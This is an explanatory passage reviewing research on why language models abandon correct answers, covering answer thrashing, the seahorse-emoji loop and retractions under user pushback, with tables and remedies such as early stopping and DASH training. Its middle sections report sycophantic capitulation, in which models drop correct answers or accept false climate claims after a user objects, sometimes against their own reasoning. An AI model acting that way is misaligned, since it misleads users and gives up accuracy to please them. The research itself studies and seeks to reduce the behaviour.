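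Anthropic looked for the memorised answer in the model's activations. It used an attribution graph, which traces an output token back to the features that contributed to it. A feature is a pattern of activity in the model that researchers can associate with a concept or an effect. The graph traced the written 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was active while the model read the problem. Anthropic also used an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. From the activations at one token of the problem statement, the oracle described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer was 48.

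The timing is the best evidence, because a slip in the calculation could not have activated the feature before the calculation began. But the analysis covers only one transcript, and Anthropic does not report switching the feature off to see whether the model would then write 24. The oracle's description is weaker evidence, because a language model wrote it and may have got it wrong.

### Memorised sequences in general

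Two months later, Anthropic revised its explanation. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, reports that wrong labels do not account for every case. The model also thrashed on common patterns such as variable names in computer code. For example, a program might call a variable "usr_cnt", and the model might keep writing the more familiar "user_count", notice the mismatch and fail again. This can happen even if no one rewarded a wrong answer. Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause the behaviour.

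A model can also replace its worked-out answer with a memorised one that happens to be correct. On one programming problem from a public benchmark, Anthropic saw a model derive, build and test its own solution, then apparently recall the official solution at the end. The code it submitted contained exactly the same helper functions as the official solution. A scorer would mark such a response correct, so models may replace worked-out answers with memorised ones more often than the visible failures suggest.

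Anthropic estimates that answer thrashing occurs in roughly one in 10,000 transcripts, and that it was about 70% less frequent in the training of Mythos Preview than in that of Opus 4.6. If the first figure refers to Mythos Preview, the rate for Opus 4.6 was about one in 3,000. The model usually recovers and gives the user the correct response, but occasionally it gives up and returns an empty answer. Anthropic did not see such distressed behaviour in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6, and does not expect it to be common outside training for either model.

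These figures cover only thrashing, in which the model responds to the mismatch by going back and forth between the two answers. They would leave out a case in which the model derived 24, wrote 48 and moved on.

Anthropic published two system cards that summer, *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Neither has a separate section on the behaviour, but each has a broader section on apparent welfare during training.

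Anthropic discusses answer thrashing as a possible welfare concern, though it is unsure whether the idea of welfare applies to its models. Across 40 examples from Mythos Preview, internal representations of emotions such as stubbornness and outrage rose when the model first wrote the wrong answer and returned to normal when it recovered. In Opus 4.6, a feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, but it was also active in many long chains of thought that expressed no distress. Neither result settles whether these models feel anything.

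### A symbol that does not exist

In answer thrashing, the correct token is available, but the model outputs another. The seahorse emoji, which led ChatGPT to produce the string of animals and corrections described earlier, is a different case because the correct token does not exist.

Theia Vogel, an independent researcher, published an influential analysis of the problem in 2025. As Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, recounts, Vogel found that the late layers of a model contain something like a combination of "seahorse" and "emoji". The network then has to turn this combination into a token. It does so by comparing its final activations $h$ with a stored list of numbers $w_i$ for each token in the vocabulary:

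$$z_i = w_i \cdot h$$

The dot means that the network multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. The score $z_i$ then goes into the softmax formula.

A toy version with three numbers, standing for "emoji", "sea" and "horse", shows what goes wrong. Suppose $h$ is (2, 1, 1). A seahorse emoji would be (1, 1, 1) and score 4, but the vocabulary has no such token. A fish emoji, (1, 1, 0), and a horse emoji, (1, 0, 1), each score 3, while the plain word "seahorse", (0, 1, 1), scores 2. The model therefore writes a fish or a horse emoji at random. This fits Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, which describes the output step picking a fish, and heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, which reports a mixture of horses, unicorns and sea creatures.

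Once the fish is in the context, the model can process it like any other text. The preceding text said a seahorse would follow, so a correction is a likely continuation. The model then tries again and fails for the same reason, because its vocabulary has no seahorse emoji. Each retraction is justified, but no further attempt can succeed, so the only way to end the cycle is to write that the emoji does not exist. In heise's test, ChatGPT eventually did this and suggested a combination of other emojis.

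The loop requires a false belief that the emoji exists as well as a missing token. No model has a seahorse emoji to write, yet heise found that Google's Gemini and Meta AI answered the question correctly. A model that says the emoji exists has a fact wrong, although Spicker argues that the model's knowledge of the world is correct and only its output fails. In a passage quoted in duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji*, Vogel suggests two origins for this belief. Many people remember such an emoji, and their posts are in the training data. The emoji's existence is also a reasonable guess because so many other sea animals have one.

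The logit lens, the method Vogel used, has limits too. It takes activations from the middle of the network and converts them into tokens as if they came from the final layer. The post that introduced it, *interpreting GPT*, cautions that the lens shows only some of what is going on inside the model. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) calls the method unreliable. The lens failed to produce plausible predictions for two families of models, and even where it seemed to work, the results were hard to interpret because different layers can represent the same thing differently.

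Vogel's analysis therefore makes it plausible that a model represents "seahorse emoji" and then writes the nearest available symbol. Reading activations does not prove that this representation causes the error. To test that, researchers would have to change the representation and see how the output changes. Outsiders also cannot apply the lens to closed models such as ChatGPT, so the explanation for those models is extrapolated from open ones.

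### Correct reasoning under pressure

The competing influence can also come from the conversation. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, studied whether a model's reasoning changes along with its answer when a user keeps objecting to that answer.

In each nine-round conversation, the model answered a question, then faced eight objections in random order, each followed by the same question. Two objections proposed a wrong answer. The rest expressed doubt, disappointment or contempt, or appealed to majority opinion or expertise. None contained evidence. The researchers used 700 questions from each of three sets: MT-Consistency (general knowledge with four options), MMLU-Pro (mostly ten options) and GSM8K (school mathematics).

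In one conversation, Qwen3-32B correctly answered C to a multiple-choice question about where tonsillar tissue occurs. When the user asked "Are you sure?", the model went through the options again in its reasoning and concluded that the answer was C, but its reply gave D.

To find such cases, the researchers had another copy of Qwen3-32B read each chain of thought, without the question, and name the option the reasoning led to. They then sorted the replies by whether the reasoning and the written answer were each right. They call correct reasoning with a wrong written answer "unfaithful capitulation".

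Among the questions that the model first answered correctly and later got wrong, the main measure is the share in which its reasoning was still correct at the first wrong answer. Thinking can be turned off in Qwen3-32B, so the same model could be compared with and without it. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and sample sizes.

| Questions | Thinking | First wrong answers | Reasoning still correct | Reasoning wrong or unclear |
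|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Consistency | on | 67 | 34 (51%) | 33 |
| MT-Consistency | off | 179 | 23 (13%) | 156 |
| MMLU-Pro | on | 40 | 20 (50%) | 20 |
| MMLU-Pro | off | 82 | 12 (15%) | 70 |

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what a model works out and what it answers. The counts suggest a milder conclusion, that thinking mainly prevented the reversals in which the reasoning also went wrong, which left cases of correct reasoning and a wrong answer as a larger share of the rest. With thinking on, cases of correct reasoning and a wrong answer rose from 23 to 34 on MT-Consistency, while the other reversals fell from 156 to 33. Even if the first number had stayed at 23, their share of reversals would have risen to 41%.

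Some of the remaining difference may come from the set-up, because with thinking off the model writes no separate chain of reasoning that could disagree with its reply. Gemma-4-31B-it, which the researchers made to reason within its reply, had similarly low shares of 19% and 22%. GPT-OSS-20B, which reasons separately, had shares of 86% and 53%. Each of these four figures is based on at most 21 reversals. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B with thinking on had a share of 32% of 25 reversals. The researchers point out that the answer to a GSM8K problem is the last step of the calculation, so the working and the written answer have little room to differ.

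Without pressure, a mismatch between the reasoning and the written answer seems to be rare, since the replies Kang and colleagues collected almost always matched the answer just stated in the reasoning.

### The probabilities at the answer

The result depends on a language model's judgement of what the reasoning concluded. A second judge, GPT-4o, read 100 of the chains that the first had classified as reaching the correct option before a wrong written answer. It chose the same option in 86, found no clear conclusion in 13 and chose another option in one. But both judges read the same text, which the researchers had cut to 6,000 characters. If the cut removed the end of a long chain, both would have missed any change of answer there.

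Researchers studied this problem in Qwen3-32B by adding the opening words of an answer at the end of its reasoning, then measuring the probability of each option letter.

| Reasoning | Written answer | Replies | Average probability of correct letter | Correct letter most likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 200 | 96% | 98.0% |
| right | wrong | 80 | 82% | 83.8% |
| wrong | right | 197 | 5% | 1.5% |

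In 67 of the 80 replies with correct reasoning and a wrong answer, the correct letter was still the most likely one at that point, so most of these chains did not contain a change of conclusion that the judges missed. The result was similar with other opening words, including the model's own. In replies with wrong reasoning and a correct answer, the probabilities also matched the reasoning rather than the answer the model went on to write.

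It is less clear why the model then wrote something else. Li and colleagues suggest that attention to the user's wrong option overrides the reasoning, since the harm occurred mostly in rounds where the user had named a wrong option. But chance could produce some of these cases. If the correct letter has a probability of 82%, sampling will still pick another letter 18% of the time, and the researchers had selected replies in which the written answer was wrong. The model may also have written an explanation before its answer, which could have changed the probabilities. Restarting each reply many times from the end of its reasoning, as in the test for chance described earlier, would help distinguish these possible causes.

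The researchers also tried to repair the answer by having the model rewrite it to match the reasoning whenever the two disagreed. On MT-Consistency, this spoiled the answer in 56% of such cases and corrected it in 13%. They attribute the failure to the reasoning, which under pressure mentions the user's wrong option as well as the correct one. Another, simpler cause may be that the rule also applied when the reasoning was wrong and the answer right, so the rewrite replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

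## Retractions after a user expresses doubt

In the experiments with Qwen3-32B, a user's objections sometimes changed only the written answer, while the reasoning still led to the correct one, and sometimes changed the reasoning too. A message as short as "Are you sure?", which contains no facts about the question, can cause this.

### What an objection is worth

An objection can still be evidence, because users presumably object to wrong answers more often than to right ones. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its correct ones. Out of every 100 answers, they object to 16 correct ones and 12 wrong ones. The chance that an answer is correct, given that a user has objected to it, is

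$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{objection}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.6} \approx 57\%$$

The model should therefore become much less confident, but its answer is still more likely right than wrong. If every question had two possible answers and the model switched after each objection, its accuracy would fall from 80% to 76%.

Changing the answer is more reasonable if the user is good at spotting errors. If an expert objects to 90% of wrong answers and only 5% of correct ones, an answer the expert objects to has an 18% chance of being right. Changing the answer is also more reasonable if the model is less accurate. With the original users, an answer they object to is more likely wrong than right if the model's accuracy is below 75%.

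Even if an objection makes the first answer less likely to be right, that answer may still be the most likely one. Suppose the first answer to a question with four options has a 40% chance of being right after an objection. If nothing distinguishes the other three options, each has a 20% chance, and the first answer is still the best choice. The model should therefore work the question out again and switch only if the new working supports another option.

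A repeated objection is weaker evidence of a mistake than the first. Someone who has objected once will probably object again whether or not the answer is right, so a ninth "Are you sure?" adds almost no information.

### Advice with a stated accuracy

In an ordinary conversation, the model does not know how reliable the user's doubts are, so it is hard to say how much weight it should give them. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, avoided this problem by giving the model advice with a stated accuracy. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, 2,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. A second message told it that another language model, with an accuracy between 50% and 100%, had also answered. The researchers invented this adviser and chose whether its answer was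 the same as Gemma's, the opposite, or blanked out.

The researchers also varied whether Gemma could see its own first answer, replacing it with "xx" in half of the conditions. A person would still remember the answer, but a model has no access to it once it is deleted from the context. The researchers still knew how confident Gemma had been because they had calculated this from its token probabilities.

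The table shows how often Gemma's second answer differed from its first. The 12% is calculated from the published averages.

| Adviser's answer | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| opposite | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| blanked out | about 12% | 0% |
| same | close to 0% | 0% |

Ordinary chats resemble the right-hand column, because the earlier answer stays in the context. In that column, Gemma changed its answer only when the adviser disagreed, never when the message merely allowed a change. The reversals were therefore caused by disagreement rather than by a second chance to answer.

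With two options, the model should ideally switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence in its first answer. The next table compares this rule with Gemma's behaviour when the first answer was hidden.

| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence above which the model should keep its answer | Confidence above which Gemma usually kept it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
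| 70% | 70% | 96% |

An adviser that is right half the time is no better than a coin flip, so its advice should have no effect. Yet when such an adviser disagreed, Gemma usually changed answers in which it had up to 77% confidence. Across all levels of adviser accuracy, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have. When Gemma could see its first answer, the figure was 2.0, after correcting for the confidence it gained from seeing that answer. Supporting advice had only 1.1 times the effect it should have had.

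Gemma changed its answer more often when the adviser was more accurate. It was right to treat disagreement as evidence, but it gave that evidence too much weight.

### Possible causes of the overreaction

In the text that models learn from, a correction probably often follows "Are you sure?", because people tend to ask when they suspect a mistake. A retraction can therefore be a likely continuation even after a correct answer, much like the apology after 91 in the invented reply. This explanation is an inference from how models learn. One could test it on base models, which have learned only from text. If they retract correct answers after "Are you sure?" as often as chatbots do, the later stages of training are not needed to explain the retractions.

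In one of those later stages, people compare pairs of replies, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Unlike an outcome reward, a preference depends on what the person thinks of the replies. Someone who wrongly believes an answer is mistaken may prefer a reply that retracts it.

Evidence for this effect goes back to 2023, when Sharma and colleagues showed that human judges tend to favour replies that match the user's beliefs, according to a summary in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to put agreement with the user above accuracy. In a sycophantic retraction, the model gives up an answer to agree with the user, without evidence against the answer. Kumaran and colleagues cite another 2023 study in which preference training could increase sycophancy, and they suggest such training as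 one cause of Gemma's overreaction.

Kumaran and colleagues also point out two ways in which sycophancy doesn't fit their results. A sycophantic model should also have given too much weight to supporting advice, but this hardly happened. The advice was also presented as coming from a language model rather than from the user. They therefore propose a general oversensitivity to contradiction. This describes the pattern well but doesn't explain its origin, and they suggest repeating the experiment with models that have had no preference training.

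### Challenging an answer many times

In the 2023 FlipFlop experiment, Laban and colleagues found that even a minimal challenge such as "Are you sure?" could make models change their answers, which often lowered their accuracy. Huang and colleagues reported the same year that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback, a task called intrinsic self-correction. Together, these findings suggest that doubt is risky because it leads the model to recheck its answer, and models are not good at telling right answers from wrong ones when they recheck without help.

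The wording of the challenge matters too. "Are you sure?" leaves open whether the answer is wrong, while "You are wrong" says that it is. An instruction to find the problems in an answer also implies that there are some. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) compared three challenges, repeating each up to nine times. The multiple-choice questions came from MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems, and MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. Two of the models received only five challenges, each with a reworded version of the question, and had to write out their reasoning. The table gives the accuracy of the first answers, followed by the lowest accuracy in any later turn.

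| Model and questions | "Think again" | "Are you sure?" | "You are wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, MathQA | 30.3% → 24.6% | 31.6% → 26.8% | 31.5% → 19.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MathQA | 40.7% → 30.1% | 41.4% → 36.4% | 41.0% → 29.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, MathQA, reworded | 81.6% → 72.5% | 81.2% → 71.5% | 80.4% → 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, MMLU, reworded | 88.6% → 86.1% | 88.8% → 86.3% | 89.5% → 84.1% |

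"You are wrong" lowered accuracy the most in every row. Using the lowest turn exaggerates the losses a little, because accuracy would vary somewhat even without a challenge. When the researchers repeated 500 questions to Gemini with no follow-up message, its accuracy varied by 0.2 to 2.8 percentage points. Most of the falls in the table are much larger, but GPT-4o's 2.5-point falls may be ordinary variation.

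*Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tested four kinds of pressuring message in six languages and found that the kind of message also mattered. In five of six combinations of model and question set, the most effective kind was significantly more effective than the next.

He and colleagues then fitted the two-state model described earlier, which they call a Markov chain. They estimated how often answers went from right to wrong and from wrong to right on 80% of the questions, then used those rates to predict accuracy on the rest. For "Think again", the prediction for the tenth answer was off by 0.4 points for GPT-4.1-nano and 3.8 for Gemini. Long-run accuracy averaged 6.6 points below first-answer accuracy for GPT-4.1-nano and 12.0 points below for Gemini. The paper's abstract gives about 8 points for Gemini, apparently because it averages in the smaller 4.0-point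 loss on reworded questions.

A chatbot would approach some of the predicted long-run accuracy levels only after far more challenges than a user would make. Gemini's accuracy never fell below 36.4% in the experiment when it was challenged with "Are you sure?", but its predicted long-run accuracy was 25.8%. If the rates stayed constant and the lowest accuracy came in the last turn, Gemini would need more than 50 challenges to complete 90% of the predicted drop.

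Doubt can also raise accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, GPT-4.1-nano started at about 10% and gained about two percentage points over the following turns. He et al. think random switching may explain this, since a model that guesses again will sometimes pick the right option. An improvement after a challenge is therefore weak evidence that the model found its mistakes.

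### Climate facts under pressure

UNESCO and University College London tested newer systems for *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report presented on 16 November 2026 at the COP31 climate summit in Antalya. In one experiment, researchers at the university asked 15 models questions about climate science and then disputed the correct answers. According to IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged*, every model eventually accepted false claims, including that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. The models answered about 90% of straightforward questions correctly, but repeated objections lowered their accuracy by 31 to 35 percentage points.

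None of the 15 models resisted every time, but that is a very high standard over many questions. The size of the fall is more striking, since a fall of 31 to 35 points from 90% means the models lost more than a third of their correct answers.

News stories disagree about another of the report's figures. Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback* quotes the report as finding that models "pivoted" eight times out of ten at the first mild disagreement. If this meant eight out of ten correct answers, accuracy would have dropped from 90% to about 18%, unless the models later changed many answers back. UA.News' *UNESCO study finds AI vulnerable to climate misinformation* and IBTimes UK report more narrowly that, of the answers that changed from correct to wrong, eight in ten did so after the first objection. This version fits the reported fall and implies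 that one mild objection lowered accuracy by roughly 25 to 28 percentage points.

Later objections had comparatively little effect, which suggests that the models held some answers weakly and gave them up at once, but held others firmly. If every objection had the same chance of overturning a correct answer, the losses would be spread more evenly over the turns. The two-state model cannot represent this difference in firmness because it gives all correct answers the same chance of being lost.

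Leona Verdadero, UNESCO's lead author, told Hindustan Times that models have a design flaw because they are "incentivised to agree with their user". The experiment supports her description of the behaviour more than her explanation of it. Some of the researchers' messages also did more than express doubt. They included plausible-sounding fabrications, and a model may treat a specific false claim as new information.

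### Firmer and less firm reasoning models

Li and colleagues found that most of the nine reasoning models they tested held to their answers much more firmly. They asked 700 general-knowledge questions with four options. Whenever the first answer was correct, they made the same eight objections as in the Qwen3-32B conversations, in random order. Every change to a wrong answer was therefore a harmful retraction. The percentages in the third column are calculated from the published counts.

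| Model | Correct answers challenged | Changed to a wrong answer at least once | Average accuracy over the eight objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 4.8% | 98.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 5.7% | 98.9% |
| Grok-3 | 597 | 6.5% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 576 | 13.2% | 96.3% |
| Grok-4.1 | 647 | 14.2% | 97.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 640 | 16.1% | 96.5% |
| Qwen-3 | 629 | 20.3% | 95.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 40.4% | 89.9% |
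| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 52.3% | 86.3% |

GPT-4o, an older model without a long chain of thought, averaged 91.3%, so seven of the nine did better. Most of the changes were temporary. The most common pattern for every model was to give wrong answers for at least two rounds and then return to the correct one. A user who stopped asking during those rounds would be left with a wrong answer.

Some newer versions retracted correct answers more often than older ones. GPT-5.2 did so more than twice as often as GPT-5.1, although their first answers were almost equally accurate, and Grok-4.1 did so more than twice as often as Grok-3. Claude 4.5 gave the most accurate first answers but retracted correct ones most often. This may be partly because it answered more of the hard questions correctly, and models may be more likely to retract correct answers to hard questions.

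Plain doubt was at least as damaging as the other messages. "Are you sure?" and "I don't agree with you. Think again." made up a quarter of the eight messages but accounted for 31% of the failures that the researchers linked to particular messages. The researchers also report that proposing a specific wrong answer produced the highest or second-highest rate of reversals in every model, but their counts do not obviously support this for DeepSeek-R1. They attribute 28 of its failures to that message, and the totals for the other categories imply that at least three other messages caused more. The difference may come from how they sorted the failures, for instance by leaving out cases where the model switched to an option the user had not named.

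The models' confidence would have been a poor guide to which answers to defend. When Li and colleagues compared a correct answer with a wrong one, the correct answer had the higher confidence only 57% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

Average accuracy fell by 1 to 14 points here, much less than the 31 to 35 points in the climate test. But the two tests used different questions and messages, so comparing them cannot show whether models have improved. The newest OpenAI model in the table is GPT-5.2, and the results may not hold for later ones such as GPT-5.6.

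### Defending a wrong answer

A test that challenges only correct answers would give a perfect score to a model that never changes its answers, even though such a model would also keep all its mistakes. Kumaran and colleagues made their latitude questions hard enough for Gemma to get about a quarter of them wrong. When Gemma could see its first answer and received no opinion from the adviser, it kept every answer, including the wrong ones. Its confidence was on average 21 percentage points too high.

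In another experiment, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, a task on which it made no mistakes. The researchers then replaced its answer in the context with the wrong one and let it answer again. Averaged over the different kinds of advice, Gemma changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, so it kept an obvious error in about a quarter of cases. When the context showed its own correct answer, it changed it only 8.8% of the time. The difference between these rates shows that it was not just copying the answer it saw.

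Seeing the earlier answer no longer made Gemma less likely to switch when the researchers told it that the answer came from another language model. It switched 33.2% of the time with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model tends to stay consistent with itself, and compare this to how people defend their past choices. An ordinary chat marks every earlier reply as the model's own, so the same tendency could lead the model to keep a wrong answer as well as a correct one.

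The two faults can partly cancel out. When Gemma saw its own answer together with opposing advice, its confidence was only about 9 points too high on average, even though it had reacted to the advice twice as strongly as it should have. Even with an average this close to the ideal, the model may keep some wrong answers because they are its own and give up some correct ones because someone disagreed.

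## Methods for keeping a correct answer

Making a model less likely to change its answers would preserve its mistakes as well as its correct answers. A remedy has to prevent more retractions of correct answers than corrections of wrong ones, and most remedies also require extra text or lose some accuracy on hard questions.

### Stopping when the answer looks stable

If a model takes back correct answers because it was trained to recheck its work, one remedy is to end the reasoning before it reconsiders. A common method makes the model give an answer at regular intervals during its reasoning and stops once several answers in a row agree.

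Caldarella and colleagues tested early stopping on their image-reasoning models. Stopping once the answer had stayed the same for five steps cut the average chain from 17.2 steps to 8.9, but accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3%. Waiting for only two steps cut the chain to 5.1 steps and accuracy to 63.2%. The rate of harmful overthinking rose from 10.1% to 18.4% with the five-step rule and to 14.1% with the two-step rule. They conclude that early stopping reduces wasted text but does not prevent harmful retractions.

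The size of that rise is doubtful. By their definition, accuracy and the harm rate add up to the share of chains with at least one correct forced answer. Cutting chains short cannot raise this share, yet in the published figures it rises from 76.6% for full chains to 82.7% with the five-step rule. The fall in accuracy alone supports their conclusion, because a rule that mainly prevented harmful retractions would have raised accuracy.

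A rule that stops a model once its answer stays the same can fail because it checks only whether the answer has changed, not whether it is right. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (Mo, Zhao and Geng, 2026) gives an example in which a model's forced answer to a mathematics problem was 37 ten times in a row. When allowed to continue, the model reached the correct answer, 46, but a rule that required three matching answers stopped it at 37.

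They also counted such cases in 3,420 chains from two models on competition mathematics. A rule that required 12 matching answers before stopping saved 32% of the tokens. In 216 cases, it stopped on an answer that the full chain later abandoned. It blocked a correction in 155 of these and kept a correct answer in only 16. In the other 45, both answers were wrong. These counts leave out chains that reached the token limit. If those chains are counted as wrong, the rule kept 57 correct answers, still far fewer than the corrections it blocked.

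Answers forced early in the chain are often placeholders that the model gives only because the prompt requires an answer. When Mo and colleagues used two different wordings to ask for an answer at the same point, the answers differed 54% of the time in the first tenth of the chain and 16% in the last third. Repeating one wording can therefore produce matching answers before the model has reached a stable one.

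None of the 3,520 agreement rules tested met any of the three preset standards. The strictest standard required saving at least 10% of the tokens while losing no more than one percentage point of accuracy. A method called DEER, which stops when the model is confident in a trial answer, met all three. At its most cautious setting, it saved 28% of the tokens and lost 0.3 points of accuracy.

DEER did worse in a broader test. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, compared ten stopping methods on five models, using default settings for the methods that need no training. On mathematics and science, DEER lost between 1.7 and 11.6 points, depending on the model. Mo and colleagues had chosen DEER's confidence threshold on practice problems, which may explain much of the difference. Nguyen and colleagues also found that a model may keep reasoning in its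 reply after the software has ended its chain of thought, so a retraction could move from the hidden reasoning into the visible text.

### Stopping when a probe says so

Datta and colleagues used a probe on the model's activations after each sentence to determine whether to stop. With Qwen3-4B, this saved about 500 tokens per question and lowered accuracy by about 2%. On the numerical problems, saving 1,000 tokens lowered accuracy by roughly 4%. A single probe trained on all the tasks did about as well as a separate one for each task.

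However, they trained the probe to predict whether the current answer matches the model's final answer. If the model is going to abandon a correct answer, the probe should learn to let it continue until it has done so. A perfect probe would therefore save a lot of text but prevent no harmful retractions. Predicting correctness is a better target, although the probe described earlier that did this saved text without raising accuracy.

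Brown, Fu and Russell (2026), in *Settle*, build a similar target into the model. They train it to produce its end-of-reasoning token once its answer matches all later forced answers. After this training, Qwen3-4B used 40% fewer tokens on a standard set of mathematics problems, and its accuracy fell from 95.2% to 94.7%. They acknowledge that a consistently wrong answer also counts as stable, but argue that stopping there is still right because further reasoning would not have corrected it. That is reasonable if the aim is to save text, but the same labels also teach the model to keep reasoning past a correct answer that it will later replace with a wrong one.

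### The most that stopping could gain

*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* measured how much accuracy a perfect stopping rule would add, using the answer key to stop each chain at its best checkpoint. The rule raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, and saved 39% of the tokens. Each gain amounts to two chains, from test sets of 110 and 80 respectively. The tests used mathematics problems without answer options, on which losses are small. The possible gain may be larger on other tasks, though lucky forced answers inflate many of the larger estimates.

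The paper also shows that stopping a model's reasoning at the wrong moment can preserve an error. In the experiment with planted self-corrections described earlier, most answers forced immediately after the false admission of error were wrong. But when the model could keep reasoning, 93.6% of its final answers were correct, almost the same as the 94.4% without the planted sentence.

### Credit for each part of the reasoning

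Training could make a chatbot less likely to abandon a correct answer, but the usual method, GRPO, gives every token in a response the same credit. It therefore penalises all of a response that reaches 101, confirms it and then switches to 91, including the correct addition.

Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, divide the chain at every answer the model states and give each segment its own credit. If $w$ is the response's ordinary credit, a token in a segment after the first stated answer receives

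$$
\begin{cases}
+|w|\,d & \text{if the segment ends in a correct answer} \\
-|w|\,g & \text{if it ends in a wrong one}
\end{cases}
$$

The factor $d$ shrinks each time the model confirms the same correct answer again, so each repeated check receives less credit. The factor $g$ grows from 1 to 3 over a wrong segment. In the example, the text before the first 101 gets a small positive credit, the confirmation gets a larger one, and the passage that leads to 91 gets a growing penalty. The method, called DASH, needs the correct answers to the training problems but no person or second model to judge the steps.

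To see what the training changed, Lee and colleagues counted six signs of unproductive reasoning: repeated passages, hedging, abandoned approaches, contradictions, repeated calculations, and unusual length for the problem. In the shortest fifth of one model's reasoning chains on AIME 2024, wrong chains had 14.6 repeated calculations per 100 words, and correct chains had 4.9. This comparison roughly controls for length but not for the problem's difficulty, which could cause both the repetition and the wrong answer.

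The table shows the percentage accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model after different kinds of training. DR-GRPO is a variant of GRPO that corrects a bias related to response length.

| Further training | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60.9 | 55.1 | 60.5 | 46.1 | 55.7 |
| GRPO | 67.3 | 53.3 | 61.8 | 45.4 | 57.0 |
| GRPO with DASH | 68.0 | 52.6 | 62.1 | 47.2 | 57.5 |
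| DR-GRPO | 66.7 | 53.3 | 62.2 | 50.3 | 58.1 |
| DR-GRPO with DASH | 67.6 | 57.4 | 65.3 | 47.5 | 59.5 |

DASH added 0.5 points to the average for GRPO and 1.3 for DR-GRPO. Two other models gained 1.5 and 4.1 points over GRPO. But adding DASH to DR-GRPO lowered accuracy by 2.8 points on AIME 2025, the benchmark where the researchers say correct answers are lost most often. In their conclusion, they nevertheless claim the best accuracy on that benchmark.

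The model trained with DASH abandoned 41% fewer approaches and noted 13% more contradictions than the model trained with DR-GRPO alone, in responses of almost the same length. This fits the aim of making checks more useful, though it is unclear from the accuracy figures whether the model lost fewer correct answers or found more of them.

### Learning from short correct solutions

*Concise-9B* (Lorup, 2026) used a simpler method on Qwen3.5-9B. Lorup had the model attempt each training problem four times, then trained it on the two shortest correct attempts, plus a small share of answers that the model worked out after reading all four. Lorup did this twice. This selection should discourage both needless rechecking, which makes an attempt longer, and harmful retractions, which make it wrong.

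On 8,983 new problems, the resulting model used 34% fewer tokens, and its accuracy was 82.0%, compared with 82.2% before. The method therefore shortened the model's output but did not increase the number of correct answers. A different model that already wrote briefly used only 1% to 4% fewer tokens.

Lorup also took forced answers every 2,048 tokens to find when each answer became fixed, meaning it no longer changed. The table shows how much of the reasoning came after that point.

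| Problems | Model | Chains that ended right | Chains that ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| hard set | original | 65% | 59% |
| hard set | Concise-9B | 46% | 41% |
| mixed set | original | 67% | 59% |
| mixed set | Concise-9B | 50% | 44% |

Wrong answers stopped changing almost as early as right ones, so a long period of stability is weak evidence that an answer is correct. When Lorup stopped the original model after three matching forced answers, its accuracy on the hard set fell by 9.2 points.

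Shorter reasoning lowered accuracy on the hardest problems. When both models could write up to 80,000 tokens, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of the 1,276 problems in the hard set than the original model did. Fifteen of those 25 were in competition mathematics, where the original model often reached the answer late in a long chain of reasoning.

### Voting over independent runs

If a retraction happens by chance, most other runs of the same question will not contain it. The user or the software can therefore run the question several times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency.

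Suppose a model always finds the correct answer but abandons it in 20% of runs. In five independent runs, the chance that at least three keep it is

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{5-k} \approx 94\%$$

Taking a vote across five runs cuts the error rate from 20% to about 6%, but generates five times as much text. If the model abandons the correct answer in 60% of runs, that answer wins only 32% of the time when those runs all give the same wrong answer. It wins 66% of the time when they all give different wrong answers, because two correct runs are then enough to win.

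Voting works best when errors scatter, and reasoning makes them scatter less. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with reasoning switched on and off. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two wrong answers, drawn from different runs, are the same:

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

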